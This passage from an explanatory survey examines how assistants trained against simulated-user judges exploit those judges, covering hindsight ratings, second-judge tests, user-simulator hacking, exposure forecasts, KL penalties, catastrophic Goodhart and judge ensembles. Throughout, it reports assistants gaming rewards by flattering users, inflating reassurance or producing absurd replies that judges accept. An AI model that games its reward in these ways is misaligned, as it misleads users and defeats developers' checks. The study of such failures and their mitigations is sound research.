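Liang and colleagues tried asking again. After each simulated purchase, a language model generated the likely outcome, such as the customer discovering whether the product had the feature they needed, and the simulated customer gave a verdict only then. The two methods reward different quantities:

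immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given an outcome simulated without the conversation

Making the user too optimistic can raise an assistant's immediate rating but not its hindsight rating, because the model that simulates the outcome never receives the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, since the assistant still gains nothing by distorting them.

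When the assistant was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. This assistant told the customer looking for 8K resolution that none of the products had it. Liang and colleagues also report an online study in which hindsight training improved both participants' satisfaction and how well they did, so using delayed ratings need not mean giving people something they dislike.

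Outcomes were easy to simulate in the shop because a table listed every feature. In Dorota's case, the model would have to guess how her manager would react to each letter, and an error in that guess could become a new blind spot. If it wrongly expected managers to back down when blamed, training would favor letters that blame them, even though the assistant had persuaded no one.

A developer could instead wait a month and ask the real Dorota whether the letter had helped. By then she would know whether the warning was still in her file, but not what a different letter would have achieved, and her manager might have removed it for unrelated reasons. To separate the letter's effect from luck, the developer would have to assign different assistants to many users at random and compare the results. Delayed signals are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that very long-term ones,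 such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are.

Users could give a reflective rating without waiting. Before rating a letter, Dorota could read the strongest argument against sending it, or see it next to a draft that admits she left early. This could correct a belief the assistant had encouraged, provided someone other than the assistant supplied the argument. But the rating would not reveal harms that build up slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports in its title a change over time, which nobody could rate after one conversation.

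Users would not report some harms even if they were asked long afterward. The user who lost interest in the film festival might say a month later that the advice had been sensible, because they never learned that the booking tool had failed.

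## Can the problem be predicted or detected before real users are asked?

A developer can often find out with little effort that a judge is bad, and can sometimes tell which of its errors an assistant will exploit first. But a judge that passes tests using only models can still be misleading, because the models that check it may make the same errors. The easiest test needs only a file of old choices or ratings, while more informative ones require generating thousands of replies or training an assistant.

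### Predicting choices people have already made

If Dorota has compared a few pairs of letters, a developer can hide some of her choices, build a judge from the rest, and count how often the judge picks the letter she picked. A judge that guessed would match her hidden choices about half the time.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) designed *SynthesizeMe* to get more out of such a small history. A language model proposes and checks reasons for the user's past choices, then writes a persona based on those reasons. The judge's prompt contains this persona and the most informative past choices. This improved the accuracy of language-model judges by 4.4% on conversations from Chatbot Arena.

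SynthesizeMe did poorly on a harder test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. A version of SynthesizeMe built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the answer that followed the list 58% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. However, SynthesizeMe is meant to learn from several questions per user, and the benchmark has only one, so the researchers had to adapt the method.

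Gemini 3 Flash itself was the most accurate judge, at 72% to 76%, and it was given no information about the user. The researchers withheld user profiles from most judges because adding raw profiles to standard reward models made those models less accurate. They attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general.

Human raters also gave the preferred answers higher average scores for general quality (factuality, relevance and helpfulness), by 0.27 to 0.67 points on a five-point scale. A judge could therefore predict three out of four of Dorota's choices without knowing anything about her.

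Other tests compare ratings instead of choices. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document. Ratings from simulated users with profiles had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. That is useful for comparing assistants, but it leaves about half of the variation in the human rankings unexplained.

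*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for simulations of specific people. A digital twin is a language model given a large amount of data about one person so that it can answer questions as that person. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. The twins also varied less than people did and were better at imitating educated, wealthier and politically moderate participants. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differ from one another, but did little to help predict a given person's exact answers.

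These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Much of what makes a tutoring session good or bad is visible in the transcript, while a survey answer depends more on the person. A judge of Dorota's letters needs to both assess the text and predict how a particular person would respond, and a good average score could hide a weakness in the second ability.

### Why accuracy on old replies can mislead

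A simulated judge that accurately predicts Dorota's past choices may still fail once an assistant is optimized against it, because optimization can favor kinds of letters that were rare or absent in the test. The invented judge with the blind spot for nurse letters had this problem.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train an assistant extremely slowly if it gives the assistant's typical replies almost the same score. A less accurate model that spreads its scores out can produce a better assistant in the same time. Suppose one judge ranks four letters correctly but scores them 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03, while another swaps the middle two but uses scores from 5 to 9. Unless training divides the score differences by the group's standard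 deviation, the first judge gives the assistant very little to learn from.

Which judge is better can therefore depend on the assistant, and a single accuracy figure can't show this. If a judge gives nearly the same score to all of one assistant's letters but widely varying scores to another's, the first assistant will learn more slowly from that judge than the second.

A more relevant set of test pairs may help. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its accuracy scores correlate with the results of both best-of-n selection and PPO training better than earlier benchmarks' scores do. But the researchers also graded the optimized answers against the users' lists of wishes, so some of the agreement may come from using the same kind of criterion twice. The comparison also doesn't show whether the users would have been satisfied.

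### Asking a second judge

A more direct test uses one judge to choose replies and another to score the chosen replies. If those replies are really better, the second judge should also score them higher.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on advice about personal problems. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 64 replies to each of 256 situations. Gemma, a larger model, picked the best reply to each, and a third model, Qwen, scored Gemma's picks.

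The researchers ran the test with two targets. The first was quality, the average of five ratings from 1 to 7: tone, understanding of the situation, honesty, potential harm and unnecessary length, with the last two reverse-scored. The second was closeness to the "persona" of a human reply, meaning its approach to giving advice. This covers how comforting or challenging the advice is, and how far it supports a realistic view of the situation and the person's own choice.

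| Target | Gain according to Gemma | Gain according to Qwen | Qwen's gain as a share of Gemma's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.95 | +0.53 | 56% |
| Persona closeness | +0.80 | +0.22 | 28% |

The gap between the judges widened as the number of replies grew, although Qwen's scores were still rising at 64 replies. When Qwen picked the replies and Gemma checked them, the shares were 63% for quality and 20% for persona closeness.

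The poor result for persona closeness may be partly due to how the researchers asked the question. Each judge scored the reply and the human reference separately on coarse scales, and the researchers measured closeness as the distance between the two scores. In another test, the judges compared each reply directly with the reference, and the correlation between their preferences rose from 0.36 to 0.71. A developer who gets a result like 28% might try rewording the judge's task before discarding the judge.

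### Why shared errors make the test too optimistic

Gemma and Qwen may overrate the same letters. Suppose each judge's score is the true value V plus an error C that both judges make and an error E that is the judge's own. If all these parts are independent and normally distributed, and both judges' own errors have the same variance, then

share of the gain that the second judge confirms = (Var(V) + Var(C)) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(C) + Var(E))

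share of the gain that is real = Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(C) + Var(E))

The second judge can't separate the shared error C from real quality V. If V and C each have a variance of 1 and each judge's own error E has a variance of 2, the second judge confirms half of the gain, but only a quarter is real. Without E, the second judge would confirm the whole gain, even though half of it came from the shared error. In this model, 56% is therefore only an upper limit on the real share of the quality gain.

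For quality, the developer could have used ordinary replies to predict the result of the search through 64 replies. Under the model's assumptions, the confirmed share equals the correlation between the two judges on ordinary replies. The geometric mean of the 56% and 63%, which allows for judges that use different ranges of the scale, is 0.59. Kumar and colleagues measured the same correlation between the judges' quality scores for replies from one assistant. The search is still worth running because the prediction might have failed for the highest-scoring replies.

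Training gave a much more reassuring result than selection. Over 250 steps of GRPO with Gemma's quality score as the reward, Gemma's average score rose by 0.38 and Qwen's by 0.41, so the full gain also appeared in Qwen's scores.

This is probably because the two methods exploit different errors. Best-of-64 can benefit from a random error in the score of a single letter. Training is less able to, because a random error on one letter doesn't teach the assistant anything that raises the score of the next. Training can only exploit errors tied to something the assistant can learn to repeat, such as a reassuring tone, and judges are more likely to share those errors. Full agreement after training could therefore mean that the replies improved, or that the assistant found something both judges overrate.

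### What people said about the same assistants

Kumar and colleagues then asked 159 people to rate replies from some of the trained assistants. Each person rated four anonymous replies to each of four situations. The most successful assistant, according to the judges, had been trained first on model-written replies whose approach was close to that of human advice, and then with GRPO on Gemma's quality scores. The table shows how people's ratings of this assistant differed from their ratings of the original Olmo.

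| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Average of Gemma and Qwen | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right tone | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| Understanding of the situation | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| Honesty and accountability | +0.98 | +0.15 |
| Potential harm | −0.36 | +0.21 |
| Unnecessary length | −0.25 | −0.02 |

Honesty ratings rose by 0.96 with Qwen as the judge and by 0.99 with Gemma, so a second-judge test would have confirmed almost all of the gain. But people's ratings rose by only 0.15. On harm, the training judge's and second judge's ratings both moved in the opposite direction from people's.

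The same judges had done better in an earlier study with 178 people, in which some of the assistants had learned to imitate advice that people had written online. Raters scored these assistants about 1.5 points less honest and 1.1 to 1.2 points more harmful. The judges predicted both changes, estimating that honesty would fall by 0.8 to 1.1 points and harm would rise by 1.2 to 1.4. Across all the replies in that study, the judges also agreed with the majority of raters on 72% to 73% of pairs.

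Overoptimization would produce this contrast, since nobody had optimized the imitating assistants to please the judges. But the earlier task was also easier, because the imitating assistants sometimes answered with little more than a blunt verdict, which even a fairly insensitive judge could detect. Within one type of assistant, where the differences were subtler, the judges' ratings had correlated only weakly with people's from the start (about 0.17 to 0.39).

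The two columns in the table are also only roughly comparable. The judges' averages cover three training runs and 1,652 situations, while the people saw replies to 163 situations. The study was exploratory, and after a correction for testing several ratings at once, the gain in honesty could be due to chance. The increase in perceived harm remained statistically significant after the correction, but only barely.

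Human raters ranked the trained assistant above the original 49.5% of the time when asked what the advice seeker would want immediately, and 56.3% when asked what would help more in the longer term. The raters said they had experience giving advice, but they were judging other people's problems, so we can't tell from their rankings what the advice seekers would have said or whether the advice helped them.

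The study is still the best evidence here on the value of a second judge, because it compares the judges' ratings of optimized replies with people's. The second judge correctly detected that the replies had changed but misjudged how much they had improved. However, people rated trained assistants, not Gemma's picks from 64 replies, so the study doesn't show how much of the 56% in the selection test was real.

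### Changing the simulated user

A second judge reads finished conversations, so it can't detect that an assistant has learned to rely on habits of the simulated user it talked to. To detect this, the developer has to have the assistant talk to a different simulator.

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reliance "user-simulator hacking." Its assistants handle customer requests such as bookings and orders by changing records in a database. The reward depends on whether the records end up in the right state, so flattering the customer can't raise it directly. But the simulated customer supplies the information the assistant needs. If a certain phrasing reliably gets the simulator to reveal an extra hint, the assistant can earn more reward without getting better at the job.

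The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. The two runs differed in the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. At 0.1, the simulator would write nearly the same message each time it was in the same situation, while at 1.0 its messages varied much more.

The assistant trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and improved faster. Its scores on tau²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, stayed high through the end of training when DeepSeek-V3.2 again played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the assistant's scores rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they dropped sharply after peaking at about 600 to 700 training steps.

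The assistant trained with the more varied customer had lower training rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving and eventually overtook the other assistant's. A developer who looked only at the training reward, or tested only with the original simulator, would have chosen the wrong assistant.

The curves alone don't show whether the first assistant learned to extract hints, as the researchers suspect, or became bad at handling phrasing it had stopped encountering. A developer would see the same warning sign in both cases. The researchers also didn't test with people, and GPT-4.1 is another simulated customer with its own tendencies. The cross-simulator tests by Suh and colleagues had the same limitation and overstated the benefit of training with role-play.

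Still, this test can detect a reversal during training. A developer can save the assistant every hundred steps, test each version with an unfamiliar simulator, and look for the point where the test score starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising. If Dorota's assistant kept scoring higher with the simulated Dorota it trained on, but its scores fell steadily with one based on another language model, it would probably be learning about the simulator rather than the real Dorota.

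### Forecasting from the highest-scoring replies

Two recent methods try to predict exploitation before it happens. The first, by Gui and colleagues, is for best-of-n selection. Since selection eventually shows users only the highest-scoring replies, the researchers check whether these are any good:

tail excess = average true value of the highest-scoring replies − average true value of all replies

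A negative value is a sign that strong selection will do harm. The developer then uses half of the data to choose a limit on the number of drafts and the other half to test whether the limit helps.

It is hard to choose how many of the top-scoring letters to check, because the tail excess can change sign with the cutoff. For the invented judge that always ranks nurse letters first, the tail excess is about −1 for the top 1% of letters. For the top 10%, it is about +1.5 because good letters far outnumber nurse letters in that group, so a developer who checked only the top 10% would miss the problem.

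In a test on mathematics problems, the method detected a failure. A reward model called Tulu chose among up to 256 answers to each problem in the MATH-500 set. When it received both the question and the answers, its top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and the accuracy of its choices did not clearly decline as the number of answers grew. When it received only the answers, the top-scoring 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. The accuracy of its choices then peaked with four answers to choose from and was 6 points lower with 256.

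Missing information alone did not explain the failure. When the researchers kept the question's place in the input but masked its content, the tail excess became positive again and the decline was not statistically significant. Tulu had no more information about the problem than before, so the format of its input seems to have mattered. A developer who changes how a judge's prompt presents Dorota's profile should therefore repeat the check, even if the profile stays the same.

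On a wider set of tasks with checkable answers, the tail excess reliably predicted where limiting the number of replies would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. This is a modest result, since the tail excess was designed to find what ranking accuracy misses. However, these tests used too few replies per question to include the rare defects for which it should have the greatest advantage.

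The method requires the true value of each reply it checks. A program can provide this for mathematics or code, but for letters somebody has to ask Dorota. The method can still help decide which letters to show her, since a dozen ratings of the drafts the judge scores highest would be more informative about best-of-64 selection than a dozen ratings of random drafts.

### Forecasting from how often an error pays

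The second method predicts which error an assistant will exploit first during reinforcement learning. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reward a flawed reply only if the assistant writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates exposure:

exposure = how often the assistant writes the flawed reply × how often the judge accepts it

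Suppose Dorota's judge wrongly accepts 90% of letters addressed to a judge, but the assistant writes one only once in 10,000 tries. The judge also accepts 30% of letters that wrongly blame the manager, which the assistant writes once in 20 tries. In a training step with 256 letters, the first error is rewarded about 0.02 times on average and the second about 3.8 times. The assistant should therefore learn to blame the manager before it learns to address a judge, even though the judge misses the latter flaw three times as often.

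Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. The judges compared the assistant's answer with the correct one, but absurd replies could fool some of them. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems. The researchers measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of flawed reply, and how often the assistant wrote them. They recorded the scores before training.

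An assistant exploited a judge's error in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the error it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That error was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the assistant wrote most often in only two.

The judges' overall accuracy did not predict which ones the assistant would exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the assistant exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was only 93.3% accurate, but the assistant exploited it in one run out of three. The more accurate judge also accepted the absurd replies more often, which hardly affected its accuracy because assistants seldom write them.

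Exposure also correctly predicted which flawed reply the assistant would exploit, and roughly when, in six further runs designed to separate the two factors. In each, one flawed reply was more common and another was more likely to be accepted. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one kind of flawed reply with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted which kind would replace it in three of them. Blocking the reply that the assistant had first exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. A rule against letters that mention nursing might give Dorota's developer a similarly short delay.

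Exploitation also depended on difficulty, occurring only on problems that the original assistant seldom solved. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of replies to these problems, so an accepted trick scored well above its group's average and got a large advantage under GRPO. On easy problems, the judges accepted about two thirds of replies, so a trick earned little more than an honest answer. Averaging exposure over easy and hard requests could therefore be misleading.

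These results are impressive, but the setting was very artificial. The assistant, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the flawed replies by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore taught it to write them before training began, and in the main experiment about a quarter of the examples it learned from were flawed. In three runs without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The method also predicts only the first error. In several runs, another flawed reply that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

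A simulated user judge would be harder to audit in this way because it gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting a reply, and an assistant can move toward an error gradually, for example by mentioning nursing once and then twice. The developer also needs to list possible errors in advance, and that list would probably not have included the exploit that Liu and colleagues found only by reading their assistant's replies.

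Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Anyone can tell that an opening brace is not the answer to a mathematics problem, but to tell whether the judge overrates letters that blame the manager, the developer needs to know what Dorota would think of them or how her manager would respond.

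## How much does it help to limit the optimization?

If a developer can't tell which letters Dorota's judge overrates, the simplest precaution is to optimize against the judge less. In experiments this often prevents large losses and sometimes adds a modest gain. But a limit only slows the exploitation of the judge's errors without correcting them, and most limits also hold back changes that Dorota wants.

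### Stopping sooner

With best-of-n selection, the developer can limit the optimization by drawing fewer drafts. The invented judge that ranks nurse letters first was most useful at about 16 drafts and did harm at 256. However, one value of n, the number of drafts, has to serve every request. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it may be impossible to know where the decline starts, especially for a single prompt. They also call n a weak form of regularization, because it controls both the search for good letters and the risk of exploits.

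A developer using reinforcement learning can stop early, releasing a version of the assistant saved before its score with an unfamiliar simulator, or its ratings from real users, began to fall. Early stopping prevents only the exploits that appear late. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, stopping at step 300 would have prevented the self-praise but not the exploitation of the chosen words. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found more undeserved reassurance in runs of just 100 steps.

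### What a KL penalty suppresses

Developers usually build a limit into training as well. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, an assistant trained on an imperfect reward may drift far from the original model and exploit the reward's weaknesses, so training commonly maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the original assistant

Here β sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the β in the curves of Gao and colleagues). If training fully succeeds, the result is

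new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(score ÷ β)

Suppose the original assistant writes only three letters for Dorota: a bland one, an honest one that admits she left early, and one that keeps mentioning that she is a nurse. The judge scores the first two accurately but badly overrates the third.

| Letter | Judge's score | True value | Original probability | With β = 2 | With β = 0.5 |
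|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 5 | 5 | 70% | 45% | 2% |
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 29% | 50% | 34% |
| Nurse | 9 | 2 | 1% | 5% | 64% |

With β = 2, the average true value rises from 5.55 to 5.87. With β = 0.5, the average score rises much further, from 5.62 to 8.26, but the average true value falls to 3.75. The true value is highest, at 5.91, when β is about 1.4.

The penalty limits the nurse letter's frequency only because the original assistant rarely wrote it. The original assistant wrote 29 honest letters for every nurse letter. Training multiplies the nurse letter's frequency relative to the honest one by exp(2/β), which is 2.7 for β = 2 and 55 for β = 0.5. This factor is above 1 for every β, so training always makes the nurse letter more common relative to the honest one. The penalty would suppress a superb letter just as much if it had the same score and were equally rare.

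Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did. The penalty kept the assistant closer to its starting point, but it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty can fail in a more extreme way, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. It requires heavy-tailed scores, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Kwa and colleagues prove that an assistant can then have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

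For example, suppose the chance that an ordinary reply scores above t is 1/t². A new assistant behaves like the original, except that in one request out of 100 it gives a reply that scores above 1,000. This raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.08. If it instead gives replies scoring above a million in one request out of 100,000, the average rises by about the same amount and the divergence is only 0.00015.

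If the extreme scores come from the judge's errors and true value has a light tail, an assistant with a divergence near zero has about the same average true value as the original assistant, however high its score. The theorem shows that such high-scoring assistants exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence.

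Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true value as far as the developer likes. But independence probably fails in practice. They suggest this is why true value fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 replies written by a Llama chat model. Its scores for random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for high-scoring text, and the best they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. This text was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. However,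 they could search only a tiny part of all possible text, and they measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties based on Rényi divergence, which punish large increases in a reply's probability more heavily, that score rose and leveled off. They saw the same contrast with unaltered scores when they trained an assistant to attack a reward model with nonsensical text.

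Part of the improvement may come from a stricter limit, because the researchers used the same penalty strength throughout and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than the KL divergence. They also used the stronger reward model in place of human judgment, so the collapse and the leveling off are only changes in that model's score.

Many simulated user judges score on a fixed scale such as 0 to 10, so they can't produce the extreme scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires. The theorem is more relevant to reward models whose scores have no maximum. But the three letters above also had scores within a fixed range, and the nurse letter still became the most common under a weak KL penalty.

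### Capping the reward

A developer can give any judge a maximum, or make high scores count for less. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares a reply's score with the scores of several reference replies and averages

1 ÷ (1 + exp(reference score − reply's score))

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the reply is better than the reference. With the bland letter as the only reference, the bland letter scores 0.50, the honest letter 0.88 and the nurse letter 0.98. The honest letter still scores well above the bland one, but the gap between the nurse letter and the honest one shrinks to 0.10.

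The cap doesn't help with best-of-n selection, because the nurse letter still ranks first. It helps GRPO, but only for a time. In a group with one bland letter, two honest ones and one nurse letter, the cap lowers the nurse letter's advantage from 1.41 to 0.93 and raises the honest letters' advantage from 0 to 0.38. Once the bland letters have disappeared, a group might contain two honest letters and two nurse letters. The nurse letters then have an advantage of 1 with or without the cap, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. Dividing by a fixed constant instead would avoid this.

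Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward has a maximum and a minimum, so it has no incentive to distinguish a huge gain or loss from an even larger one. For Dorota, a cap could hide the difference between a competent letter and the rare one that gets the warning removed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns more generally that each component added to a reward gives the assistant something new to exploit.

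### Softer ways to choose a draft

Softened best-of-n selection draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always showing the top one. A large β makes the drafts almost equally likely to be picked, while a small β makes the method nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. Yu and colleagues say that a KL-regularized method by Khalaf and colleagues was only slightly better than ordinary best-of-n, probably because a moderate n already keeps the KL divergence small.

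Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in a reply's relative probability. Their system draws a set of drafts and uses the scores to calculate a cutoff c. It then goes through drafts one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds c, and shows the user the first one it accepts. The target is

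new probability = original probability × max(0, (score − c) ÷ β)

With β = 0.5, the chi-squared method's cutoff for Dorota's three letters is 5.4. The bland letter disappears, the honest one becomes 3.2 times as likely, reaching 93%, and the nurse letter becomes 7.2 times as likely, reaching 7%. A KL penalty that keeps the nurse letter at 7% would leave the honest one at only 57%. The chi-squared method does better here because a letter's probability grows in proportion to its score above the cutoff, rather than exponentially with its score as it does under the KL penalty. But the nurse letter's probability still grows by a larger factor than the honest one's, and with β = 0.02 only the nurse letter would be left.

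Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, the loss compared with a better target assistant is at most on the order of

√(C × the judge's mean squared error)

The bound assumes that scores and true values lie in a fixed range and that the judge's error is small on average for the original assistant's ordinary replies. C, the coverage, measures how rare the target's replies are for the original assistant. If the target always writes a kind of letter that the original writes once in 100 tries, C is 100. In the worst case, no method can do much better than this bound, and drawing more drafts can't push the result below the guaranteed level. However, the right β depends on C and the judge's error, and a developer usually knows neither.

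The researchers tested the method with three sets of questions and four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 answers per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers reported its results at the best β but left best-of-n at 8,192 answers, far more than a careful developer might use.

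### Pessimism about unfamiliar replies

Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared limit too conservative because it penalizes every move away from the original assistant, whether or not the judge is unreliable there. Their method, which they call caution, lowers the scores of individual replies that look unfamiliar:

adjusted score = judge's score − λ × unfamiliarity

They measured how unfamiliar an answer was by the error of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The error should be low for answers like those the network has seen and high for others. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500 problems, and the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

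| Choosing by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score with the penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and more than half of it on BigBench-Hard. The paper says accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more answers, but its own table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

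The last row shows that most of the improvement came from choosing familiar-looking answers. On GSM8K, also using the judge added about one point. On the two harder sets, the developer would have gotten better results by ignoring the judge.

The penalty's weight did not have to be tuned exactly. On GSM8K, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 both gave an accuracy of at least 80% with 512 answers, though 0.2 gave only 72.5%. A more accurate network was no better at detecting bad answers, apparently because it could also reproduce unfamiliar ones.

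Penalizing unfamiliar answers may work better in mathematics than in letters. On one problem in the paper, the answer the judge scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. The paper's theory assumes that the judge errs only in ways that ordinary answers don't reveal. But a letter that blames Dorota's manager could look ordinary and still score too high, and the penalty wouldn't correct that. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other alignment tasks, but they didn't test personal assistants or real users.

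### Why unusual users lose more

How typical a response is of the original assistant is also a poor guide to its quality when a user wants something unusual. Suppose Dorota wants three-sentence letters, which the original assistant rarely writes. If a developer sets the same limit for everyone, that limit may stop the assistant from giving her what she asked for.

If the original assistant writes the kind of letter a user wants with probability p, an assistant that always writes that kind has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the original. The last column below shows how often an assistant could write such a letter under a KL limit of 3.

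| How often the original writes it | KL divergence needed to always write it | Highest share under a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 53% |

A user with common tastes gets everything they want, while a user with rare tastes gets what they want about half the time. The same limit would also allow an exploit that originally appeared in as few as one in 1,000 replies to appear in about half of them. For a user with rare tastes, the limit therefore holds back replies they want without preventing the exploit.

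Chi-squared regularization doesn't remove the conflict. Huang and colleagues don't discuss personalization, but their bound implies that unusual users are harder to serve safely. Suppose one user prefers letters that the original writes once in 10 tries, and another prefers letters it writes once in 1,000. For the second user, C is 100 times larger and the possible loss is 10 times larger, even if the judge's average error is the same for both.

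### Separate limits for users and behaviors

Developers could try to avoid this conflict by setting limits for each user or each behavior. None of the studies discussed here tested either approach for personal assistants, so what follows is speculative.

A developer could allow more optimization for users whose judges are based on more evidence. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that logarithm is 2.5 for a dozen comparisons and 6.9 for a thousand. But this would allow more optimization for people who rate many replies, not for people with unusual tastes. If Dorota rated only a dozen letters, her assistant would still have to stay close to the original model.

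Changing the starting point might work better. The developer could first tell the original assistant to write three-sentence letters, then measure the KL divergence from that version. If the instruction made such letters appear half the time instead of once in 100 tries, the divergence from always writing them would be only 0.7 instead of 4.6. The risk is that anything else in the instruction could also change the starting point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement, and a KL penalty measured from an assistant with such a profile would not penalize that extra agreement.

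Limits on separate behaviors are possible because the KL divergence splits into parts. For length,

KL of the letters = KL of their lengths + average KL among letters of the same length

The developer could put a weak penalty on the first part and a strong one on the second, so the assistant could write much shorter letters without changing much else. Length is a good candidate for the weak penalty because Dorota has said what length she wants and a program can check it. Loosening the limit on tone because Dorota dislikes lectures would be riskier, since the assistant could also stop telling her that she should admit she left early.

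## Do several judges, or more human-like ones, solve the problem?

Limiting the optimization leaves the judge's errors in place. A developer could instead try to correct them by using several judges or by making the simulated Dorota more like the real one. Several judges help when they make different mistakes, but not when they all overrate the same letter. More lifelike simulated users have produced better assistants in some tests. But developers often train these simulators against judges too, and the simulators learn to exploit those judges.

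### Three ways to combine scores

A judge ensemble turns several scores into one reward. The simplest rule is to take the mean. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so a letter scores well only if every judge likes it. Another subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose three judges score four letters for Dorota, and λ is 0.5.

| Letter | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − penalty | Dorota's own rating |
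|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 | 7 |
| Keeps mentioning nursing | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Long and polished | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Three sentences | 9, 5, 5 | 6.3 | 5 | 4.6 | 9 |

Unlike the mean, the cautious rules rank the nurse letter below the honest one. But the long, polished letter gets the highest reward under every rule because all three judges overrate it equally. The cautious rules also penalize the three-sentence letter, which Dorota would like best, because only one judge rates it highly. The disagreement penalty gives it the same reward as the nurse letter.

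Taking the minimum also works badly when one judge is two points harsher than the others, because that judge's score becomes the reward almost every time and the other judges have little effect. The developer should put the judges' scores on a common scale before taking the minimum.

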